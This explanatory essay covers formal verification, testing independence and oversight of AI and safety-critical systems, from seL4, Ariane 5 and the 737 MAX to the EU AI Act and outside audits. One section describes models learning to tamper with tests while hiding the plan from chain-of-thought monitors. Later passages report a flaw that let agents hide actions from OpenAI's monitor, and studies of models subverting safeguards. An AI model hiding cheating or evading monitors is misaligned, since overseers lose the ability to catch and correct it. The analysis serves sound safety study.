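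The developers of seL4 have published an unusually frank list of assumptions. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart, and it has a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes for granted that:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct;
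- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- the hardware works as the model describes, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it;
- other devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.

A separate proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which they could leak. The developers know this is false, because the proof does not cover leaks through timing. They also acknowledge a weakness in how the proof treats the kernel's own use of memory. They proved the conditions they thought necessary, but the proof checker cannot confirm that they didn't miss any.

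The list of assumptions used to be longer, because in 2009 the proof covered only the kernel's source code and users had to trust the compiler. According to seL4, the developers have since extended the proof to the compiled program, though only for some processors. They argue that assumptions are not limitations, because a sceptic can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code.

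This argument is good as long as somebody examines the list. The kernel does not keep out devices that write to memory, and according to a message on the seL4 mailing list, their absence is an assumption "that you need to validate for your system". The proofs also cover only the combinations of processor and settings that seL4 lists, so a company that changes a setting may be running an unverified kernel.

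### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its engineers had reused software that was safe only on the trajectory of an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how this happened.

Two identical units measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement, one active and the other a running spare. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without realigning the unit, which took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would stay the same.

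The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which caused an error if the number exceeded 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for such risks and found seven variables that could cause this error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, which could not reach the limit in its first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

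About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the number exceeded the limit in the spare unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

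The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where a working spare can take over, but a design error affects both units at once. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind, and the supplier had complied. Ariane 5 therefore had a mistake in ψ as well as in φ. The Board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates.

Engineers had tested Ariane 5's inertial reference units under harsher physical conditions than they expected in flight, but never with the rocket's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The project also simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. It had planned to include the units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the real units already qualified. After the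 accident, engineers ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

A formal proof might not have saved Ariane 5. To prove that the conversion never fails, an engineer needs an upper limit on the horizontal variable, and one who took that limit from Ariane 4 would have obtained a valid proof. But the proof would have required writing the limit down, and a colleague on Ariane 5 might have noticed it. In the actual source code, the Board found no justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and outside reviewers missed the decision because there were so many documents.

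The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also rejected the view that software should be assumed correct until someone shows it to be at fault.

### Bugs around verified code

Assumptions can also fail inside the computer, where verified code meets unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with computer-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers and follows a protocol that keeps their copies of the data consistent. Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

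| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tool approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
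| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

Many of the shim-layer bugs came from assumptions about the network. Verdi's code handled each user request as if it had arrived in one piece, but networks often deliver a message in parts, and a partial request crashed the server. The specification bugs had no effect on the systems as built. To show that they were still dangerous, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew their specification left out that protection.

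Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol bugs, in systems with proofs. They found no protocol bugs, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. One bug did appear in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. The proof did not cover memory limits, so a server could run out of memory while helping another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

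The three systems were prototypes, so 16 bugs is not a typical number for verified software. But CompCert, the C compiler with the computer-checked proof, also had errors only in the parts its proof did not cover. This pattern helps testers because the code where verified and unverified parts meet is usually a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this code that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

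### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but processors round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it comes to 1. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 in both. When a network adds up thousands of numbers, the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

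Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a safety proof even when nobody has tampered with the network. They trained two small image classifiers and chose 32 images for each that a verifier called MIPVerify had proved safe from small alterations. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it safe. They then used the verifier to find a permitted alteration that almost changed the label, and adjusted its pixels at random by less than a millionth. They ran each network using five methods of calculation and found a permitted alteration that changed the label in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, and another for only 8.

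Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved their images to the edge of what the verifier could prove. For ordinary images, the danger seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked every test image that an exact-arithmetic method had certified on three classifiers, allowing alterations of the usual size. The attacks found no false certificates, although they could have missed some.

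Rounding can do much more damage when a saboteur exploits it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a rounding-sensitive calculation like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ inside a classifier and made its answers depend on the result. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, which was sensitive to the order of addition, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN, and all eight failed to detect the version that depended on precision.

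Murray also sabotaged a classifier of handwritten digits by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The network's accuracy hardly changed and the exact-arithmetic method still certified 9,549 images, but at least 24 of the certificates were now false. Rounding is therefore a much smaller risk for someone who trains their own network than for someone who downloads one from a stranger.

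Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving safety against alterations of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because the error can be far larger than that margin on some networks. They suggest that verifiers state which ways of running the network their results cover. Szász and colleagues also expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

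Murray's own method assumes standard rounding. It certifies an image only if the leading label's score exceeds every other score by more than the alteration could erase, plus an allowance for rounding. On most of the models tested, this allowance ruled out few certificates, but so far the method covers only fairly simple networks. A computer-checked proof covers the method's theory but not the program Murray ran in the experiments, so anyone relying on the program's certificates has to assume that it matches the theory.

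### When the system changes after the check

Developers keep changing their systems after a check, and a result survives only if it also covers the changed version. The two-unit network from the discussion of proof shows how this can happen. With adjustable weights a and b, neither of them negative, it becomes

y = ReLU(ax) + ReLU(−bx)

For x between −1 and 1, the largest output is the larger of a and b. The original network had a = b = 1, and the specification required y to be at most 1.5. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the network (trains it further on new examples) and a rises to 1.2. The network still meets its specification, but the old proof doesn't show this, because it was about the original network. A verifier could instead have proved the requirement for all values of a and b up to 1.5, and that result would still hold after any fine-tuning that kept a and b within that limit. If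 a rose to 1.6, the network would violate the specification at x = 1. Fine-tuning a large language model can change billions of such numbers, and nobody knows comparable limits for them.

Some results are general enough to hold after many kinds of change. CompCert's proof covers every program it might compile, so a new program doesn't affect it. seL4's proof still holds when a new application runs on the kernel, provided the proof's assumptions remain true, but not when someone edits the kernel itself. The theorem behind randomized smoothing applies to any classifier, but the probability p is measured for a particular one, so whoever replaces the classifier has to measure p again. A count of trials without a failure also restarts from zero after a change, unless there is some other reason to think the change is harmless.

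Giving a model a new tool can invalidate an earlier test result, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose testers find that a language model writes a destructive command in one out of 10,000 conversations. In a chat window, a person would have to copy the command and run it. If the developer then lets the model run commands itself, a million conversations a day would produce about 100 destructive commands, each of which the computer may carry out. The tool also sends error messages and file contents back to the model. The testers never tried inputs like these, so the rate they measured may no longer be right.

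Developers therefore need to recheck any result that depended on the part they changed, or on surroundings that the change affects. Reusing unchanged code in a new setting also counts as a change, as Ariane 5 shows. Re-verification is part of normal work even for software with full proofs. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues call it "inevitable" in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), which describes their proof of the protocol Verdi uses. Re-verification is more frequent with machine learning systems because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, engineers develop them through repeated improvement.

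The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned changes to a device in advance. Normally, a manufacturer may need new permission to make a significant change. Under a December 2022 law, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new application. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules.

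A hypothetical plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the maker retrain the software on images from a new scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set. By approving the plan, the FDA would approve the method of re-verification in advance, but the maker would still have to test each new version. If the test set contained no images from the new scanner, a version that failed on those images could pass.

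### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that can be checked while the system runs, even if that means assuming more than the proof needs. For example, a car may be able to drive safely in some kinds of fog but not in others. If it can't tell them apart, its designers can instead assume that visibility is at least 100 metres, because the car can measure visibility.

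The system also needs a safe fallback for when an assumption fails. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system as long as a monitor finds that a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. Otherwise the monitor switches to the simple one.

Consider a cart driving toward a wall, with a neural network choosing its speed. The fallback controller only brakes. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the cart's speed, a its greatest possible acceleration, b its braking rate and T the time between the monitor's checks. In the worst case the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The monitor leaves it in charge only if the cart could still stop after that:

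d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 10 metres a second, with a = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 11.4 metres. Once the cart is closer to the wall than that, the monitor applies the brakes. The proof that the cart never hits the wall doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds when the developers retrain the network.

The proof still depends on assumptions. If the floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well, the cart needs 20 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at more than 6 metres a second. A monitor could measure how well the brakes grip, but its designers would have to think of measuring that. They would also have to leave enough time to react and make sure that a safe state exists, because some systems, such as a rocket just after lift-off, can't stop the way a cart can.

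Ariane 5 had both a monitor and a fallback. The software detected the error, and a spare unit was running. But the spare ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. In a Simplex design, the fallback is a different, simpler program that engineers can verify separately.

Monitoring can't replace the check before deployment, because the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need checking before anyone relies on them. It also can't show in advance how often the system will switch to the fallback. A driverless car that stops at the roadside every five minutes may satisfy its safety proof and still be useless, or cause crashes behind it. But once the system is in use, monitoring records can show which assumptions fail and how often. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using these records to estimate how likely the system is to run for a given period, such as the next hour,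 without failing, because checks before release may miss conditions that nobody knew about during development.

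## Keeping the check independent of the design

A passed test is weaker evidence if the designers knew the test while they were building the system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare design to training and verification to testing. Researchers who train an image classifier withhold some labelled images from the learning algorithm, then use them to check whether the classifier has learned something general or only memorised its training images. Human designers can overfit too, because if they know every check in advance, they may fix only the problems those checks detect.

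They therefore propose withholding part of the specification from the people who build the system. When the stakes are very high, some criteria should "always be withheld from the design process" and be used only in the final decision about whether to deploy.

Critch and Krueger give this warning in a passage that otherwise recommends formal verification. They want more proofs because some failures, such as an AI system overthrowing human society, are too dangerous to look for by experiment. But developers will also want to run a good automatic check every day, and Critch and Krueger cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Whoever invents a useful check then has to decide whether to publish the code or keep the details hard to reproduce.

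### Two hundred candidates, one hundred tests

Suppose a team builds 200 versions of a system and runs 100 tests on each. Every version fails on 5% of inputs, although the team doesn't know this. A single version passes all its tests with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one of the 200 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The team picks a version that passed and reports 100 tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate should be below 3% with 95% confidence, but the true rate is still 5%. All 100 results are genuine, but the rule applies to a system chosen before the test, and the team chose this one because of its score.

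Another 100 tests, not used to choose the winner, would almost certainly expose the mistake. The winner would fail at least one of them with probability 99.4%, and about five on average.

A team with no fresh tests can instead adjust for the number of versions it tried. It divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the 200 versions and solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05/200, which gives an upper limit of about 8% on the failure rate. That limit is correct, but lowering it to 3% would take about 270 tests without a failure. The team has to count every version it tried, including the ones it threw away.

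The 70% figure holds only if the versions fail independently. Versions from one team usually share many faults, which makes it less likely that one of them will pass by luck. But designers seldom make changes at random. If a version fails five of 100 tests, they could add a special rule for each of those five inputs, and it would then pass every test while still failing on about 5% of new inputs. Most designers would look for the underlying cause instead, but either fix would produce a perfect score.

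Withheld tests also become less useful over time, because inputs are no longer secret once an assessor tells the designers that the system failed on them. Even with new tests for every attempt, a system can still pass by luck. If a team keeps submitting new versions with a 5% failure rate, there is an even chance that one will pass all 100 new tests within 117 attempts. The assessor therefore needs a record of past failures as well as a supply of new tests.

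A designer might reasonably object to being judged on a requirement that nobody mentioned. An assessor can largely avoid this by publishing the requirement but keeping some of the specific checks private. For example, the designer of a train's doors knows that they must stay closed while the train is moving, but the assessor doesn't have to announce that one check will involve a speed sensor stuck at zero.

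### When designers can safely reuse a proof

If the specification states the full requirement, a sound verifier never passes a bad version, no matter how many versions the designers try. They can therefore run the verifier as often as they like, and hiding it from them has no benefit.

Real verifiers have bugs, and a long search can find them. If a verifier wrongly accepts one bad network in a million, a team that checks a single network is very unlikely to encounter the error. But an automated search through ten million bad networks would find about ten that the verifier accepts.

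Reuse also does harm when the proof is valid but covers only part of the requirement. A network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies the property that small alterations never change the label. A collision-avoidance network that always advises a strong left turn likewise satisfies the property that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. These faults would be noticed before release, but a less obvious fault of the same kind could be missed.

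Suppose that one design in ten is good in every respect, including a property A that a verifier can prove. Of the remaining designs, 20% happen to have A as well. A design with a proof of A is then good in every respect with probability

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18) ≈ 36%

Suppose the assessor gives the verifier to the designers, and they all revise their designs until they can prove A, without changing anything else. Every design now has a proof, so the probability falls to 10%. The proofs are as valid as before, and the designs are better in one respect, but having A is no longer a sign of careful work in general. An assessor who withheld a second property from the designers could still tell the designs apart.

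The specification for a system that learns from examples is nearly always partial. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI, made this point in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). The training examples cover only some cases, so the developers then have to find out whether the system has learned what they wanted or only memorised the examples.

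### Hiding a model's reasoning from its grader

One AI developer now applies a version of this rule during training. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A separate monitor can read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to tamper with the tests the model is supposed to pass.

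If the grader also reads the chain of thought and penalises plans to cheat, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks and reveals it in the chain of thought in 90 of them. After training with this grader, it cheats on 80 and reveals it in 4. The monitor's alarms have fallen by more than 95%, but cheating has fallen by only 20%.

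OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That reasoning then serves as Critch and Krueger's withheld criterion, since training rewards what the model does and leaves the reasoning available for a check.

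Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI's graders scored chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and the company investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety non-profit, assessed that investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

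The rule applies to the automatic grader, but researchers still see what the monitor reports. If they keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they are selecting by hand for a clean chain of thought. This is slower than automatic grading but is the same process that produced the winner among the 200 candidates.

A withheld criterion can also lose its value without anyone training on it. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that monitoring models through their chain of thought may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons. Models that are better at predicting text before reinforcement learning can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its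 chain of thought contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

### A second person

Withheld tests don't help if the tester has misunderstood the requirement in the same way as the designer. Suppose a programmer has to make an aircraft sound a warning below 500 feet. The programmer takes this to mean height above sea level, writes the code accordingly, and tests it over the sea, where it works. A colleague who takes the requirement to mean height above the ground would test it at an airport in the mountains and find the fault.

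The main standard for software on airliners, DO-178C (2011), therefore requires independence for some checks. Someone other than the developer of an item has to verify it, or a tool has to do an equivalent job. The number of such checks depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
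| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

A colleague of the designer may qualify as the second person. A colleague can often catch a coding error but is less likely to catch a mistaken belief that the whole company shares.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through a long certification process with many reviewers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

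Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, two levels below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, where pilots faced the tail movement but not the sensor failure behind it. On the two flights, the sensor failure also shook the control column and set off several other warnings, so those pilots had much more to deal with than the pilots in the simulator.

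The assumption was consistent with industry guidance, as the Indonesian investigators of the first crash noted, so reviewers had little reason to question it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change.

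The assumptions φ in "if φ, then ψ" included a pilot who reacts correctly within seconds. The reviewers took these assumptions from Boeing and mostly checked whether ψ followed from them. Extra reviewers would have added little. Ten independent reviewers who each have an even chance of missing an error will all miss it about once in a thousand cases, but if they all rely on the same mistaken document, they may all miss it every time.

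Boeing had evidence against the assumption. A congressional investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. An outside reviewer with access to Boeing's test records and a reason to question the assumption could have found that evidence.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain safety findings to that manufacturer.

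### Who does the checking under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for robust design and for checking. Article 15 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The article covers faults as well as attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Under Article 43, the system must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A provider that skipped the assessment would break the law even if its system were very robust.

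Whether an outsider takes part in the assessment depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied recognised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, otherwise | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
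| Safety components of products covered by certain other EU laws | Whoever must assess the product under those laws | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The outside body, called a notified body, must be independent of the provider and must not have taken part in designing the system. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to carry out its own. A company that sells recruitment software doesn't need a notified body. It examines its own quality system and technical documents and declares that the software complies, even if there are no recognised standards to check it against. A biometrics company would have to use a notified body if there were no such standards.

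The Act relies heavily on self-assessment because, according to its preamble, outside certifiers still have little experience with this kind of product. National authorities can also investigate systems already on the market and impose fines, but an investigation after release can't protect the first people the system affects. Articles 15 and 43 apply only to high-risk systems, not to a general-purpose AI model as such, although a high-risk system may be built around one.

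### Outside auditors at AI companies

Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The value of any audit depends partly on what the auditor checks against. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own safety plan will accept whatever assumptions the plan contains, as the reviewers of the 737 MAX did.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Developers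 know a great deal about how their models fail, so their involvement could improve the standards, but they would also be helping to write the standards used to assess them.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Two outsiders found these faults in three weeks, which is good evidence that a separate check can add something to a developer's own work.

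The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the reviewers published a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Under the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo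 may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms are better for readers than the summer review's, because readers can at least learn that something is missing and how much it matters. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, but thezvi points out that they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

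### The case against a separate inspection

Some engineers think a separate check puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Kohli compares AI to bridge building, where keeping the bridge up is the job of everyone who works on it, not just a few "bridge not falling down engineers". In his view, making AI reliable is part of making it work at all. Wiblin and Harris add that Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has suggested that if this is right, the term "AI safety research" may no longer be needed. In the 1980s, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming similarly told manufacturers to build quality into a product instead of depending on inspection to achieve it.

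One reason is that a fault in the basic design may cost far more to correct in a finished product than on paper. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote in 2001 that a software problem is often 100 times more expensive to fix after delivery than during early design, though for small systems the factor is closer to five. The evidence is mixed. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects and did not find it. But retraining a large AI model is expensive, and a company that has already paid for training and announced a release date will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

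Separate inspection can also make people careless. Suppose a designer working alone catches 90% of serious faults. If an inspector independently catches 90% of the rest, only 1% of the faults remain. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, 16% remain, compared with 10% if there were no inspector. If both catch the same share, that share must be above about 68% for them to miss fewer faults than the designer working alone.

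A single inspection before release will also miss problems that only appear in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, describes an argument for a system's safety that continues from development until after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used what it learned to write new evaluations and improve the model and its monitoring, then restored limited access.

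These are strong arguments against leaving safety to an inspector at the end, but Critch and Krueger don't recommend doing that. Designers can have hundreds of tests for daily use while an assessor withholds a few dozen others. An independent check can also happen early. Apollo's assessment, for example, covers models during training, when OpenAI can still change them.

Bridge building also relies on separate checkers. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970, including one in Wales and one in Australia. A British inquiry, the Merrison Committee, then recommended independent checks of both the design and the method of construction. For the most complex highway structures in Britain, a separate organisation now checks the designers' work, but the designers are still responsible for making sure the bridge stands.

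Designers have little reason to be thorough if they can submit a poor system without consequences and wait for the inspector to list its faults. OpenAI's guidelines try to prevent this. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, the guidelines say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The reviewers include the head of safety, but all of them are OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

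Learning from use does not remove the need for withheld tests either. After its long-running model failed, OpenAI used those failures both to improve the model and to write new evaluations. A good score on those evaluations would show that the model no longer fails in those ways. To find out whether it also behaves well in other situations, someone would have to test it on failures its designers had not been working to remove.

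## Designing systems so that they can be verified

Developers can also design a system to be easier to check. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and a similar limit applies to most questions about what programs do. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, argues that engineers don't need to verify every program, because they can choose to build ones they know how to verify. Seshia and colleagues call the ideal "correct-by-construction", meaning that engineers verify the system as they design it. Existing methods make proofs much easier to find, but AI systems still need a separate check at the end.

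### Certified training

Adversarial training searches for the worst alteration of each training image, so it may miss the real worst case. Certified training replaces the search with a limit that the loss cannot exceed. For each image, the training program:

1. takes the whole box of permitted alterations, such as every image within 8 of the original in each pixel value;
2. carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer, as a simple verifier does;
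3. finds the lowest score the correct label could get and the highest score every other label could get;
4. calculates the loss as if the network had given all those scores at once;
5. adjusts the network to reduce a mixture of this loss and the ordinary one.

The training loss is (1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (worst-case limit), where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the worst-case limit. Developers usually start with a tiny box of inputs and widen it during training, because at first the ranges for a full-sized box are too wide to be much use.

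The two-unit network from the discussion of proof shows why this reduces accuracy. Its output is y = ReLU(ax) + ReLU(−bx), and the specification requires y to be at most 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the network should output the absolute value of x. With a = b = 1, it does this perfectly and meets the specification, but the range method gives an upper limit of a + b = 2, which is too high to prove that the network meets it.

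A training program can lower the limit by adding a penalty of 0.1 × (a + b − 1.5) to the loss whenever a + b is above 1.5. The network's average squared error is ((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²)/6, and the sum of this error and the penalty is lowest when a and b are both 0.75. The limit is then exactly 1.5 and the proof succeeds, but the network outputs 0.75 instead of 1 when x is 1.

The original network already met the specification, so it lost accuracy only because the limit was loose. Adversarial training would not have changed it, since no input violated the specification. Loose limits are one reason the CIFAR-10 networks with the best certified accuracy misclassify so many ordinary images.

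Researchers still run a separate verifier on the finished network. Training uses a fast, crude method because it has to calculate a limit for every image many times, whereas the final verifier can spend minutes on one image. If the penalty in the example had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, training would stop at a = b = 0.85. The calculation inside the training loss would then give a limit of 1.7, which would not prove the requirement. A verifier that splits the inputs at zero would prove it easily, because the true maximum is 0.85.

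The training loss is also an average over the training images, and each proof covers only the region around one image. A low average doesn't show that the network is safe around an image outside the training set. Some recent methods train on limits for a box smaller than the one to be certified, because this preserves more accuracy. A low loss is then a good sign, but it doesn't prove anything about the full box.

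### Building a controller from its specification

Certified training pushes a network toward meeting its specification, but the network may still fall short. Reactive synthesis, one of the examples of correct-by-construction design that Seshia and colleagues give, instead uses a program that takes the specification and either produces a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists.

Suppose a water tank must always stay at level 1, 2 or 3. Each minute, zero or one unit of water flows in, and if the valve is open, one unit drains out. The valve responds to each command one minute late. The synthesis program treats this as a game against the inflow and lists all six combinations of level and valve position. It rules out level 3 with the valve closed, because the tank could reach level 4 before the valve opens, and level 1 with the valve open, because the tank could run dry.

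Next it crosses out any combination from which every possible order might lead to one already crossed out, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here nothing more goes, and the four remaining combinations give the controller:

| Level | Valve now | Order for the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | Keep it closed |
| 2 | Closed | Open it |
| 2 | Open | Close it |
| 3 | Open | Keep it open |

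If the specification allowed only levels 1 and 2, the program would cross out every combination. Before anyone built a controller, the engineer would learn that none could meet the specification with such a slow valve.

The controller is correct for every possible sequence of inflows, provided that no more than one unit arrives each minute and the valve responds on time. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of tanks, and ten tanks that had to be controlled together would have about 60 million.

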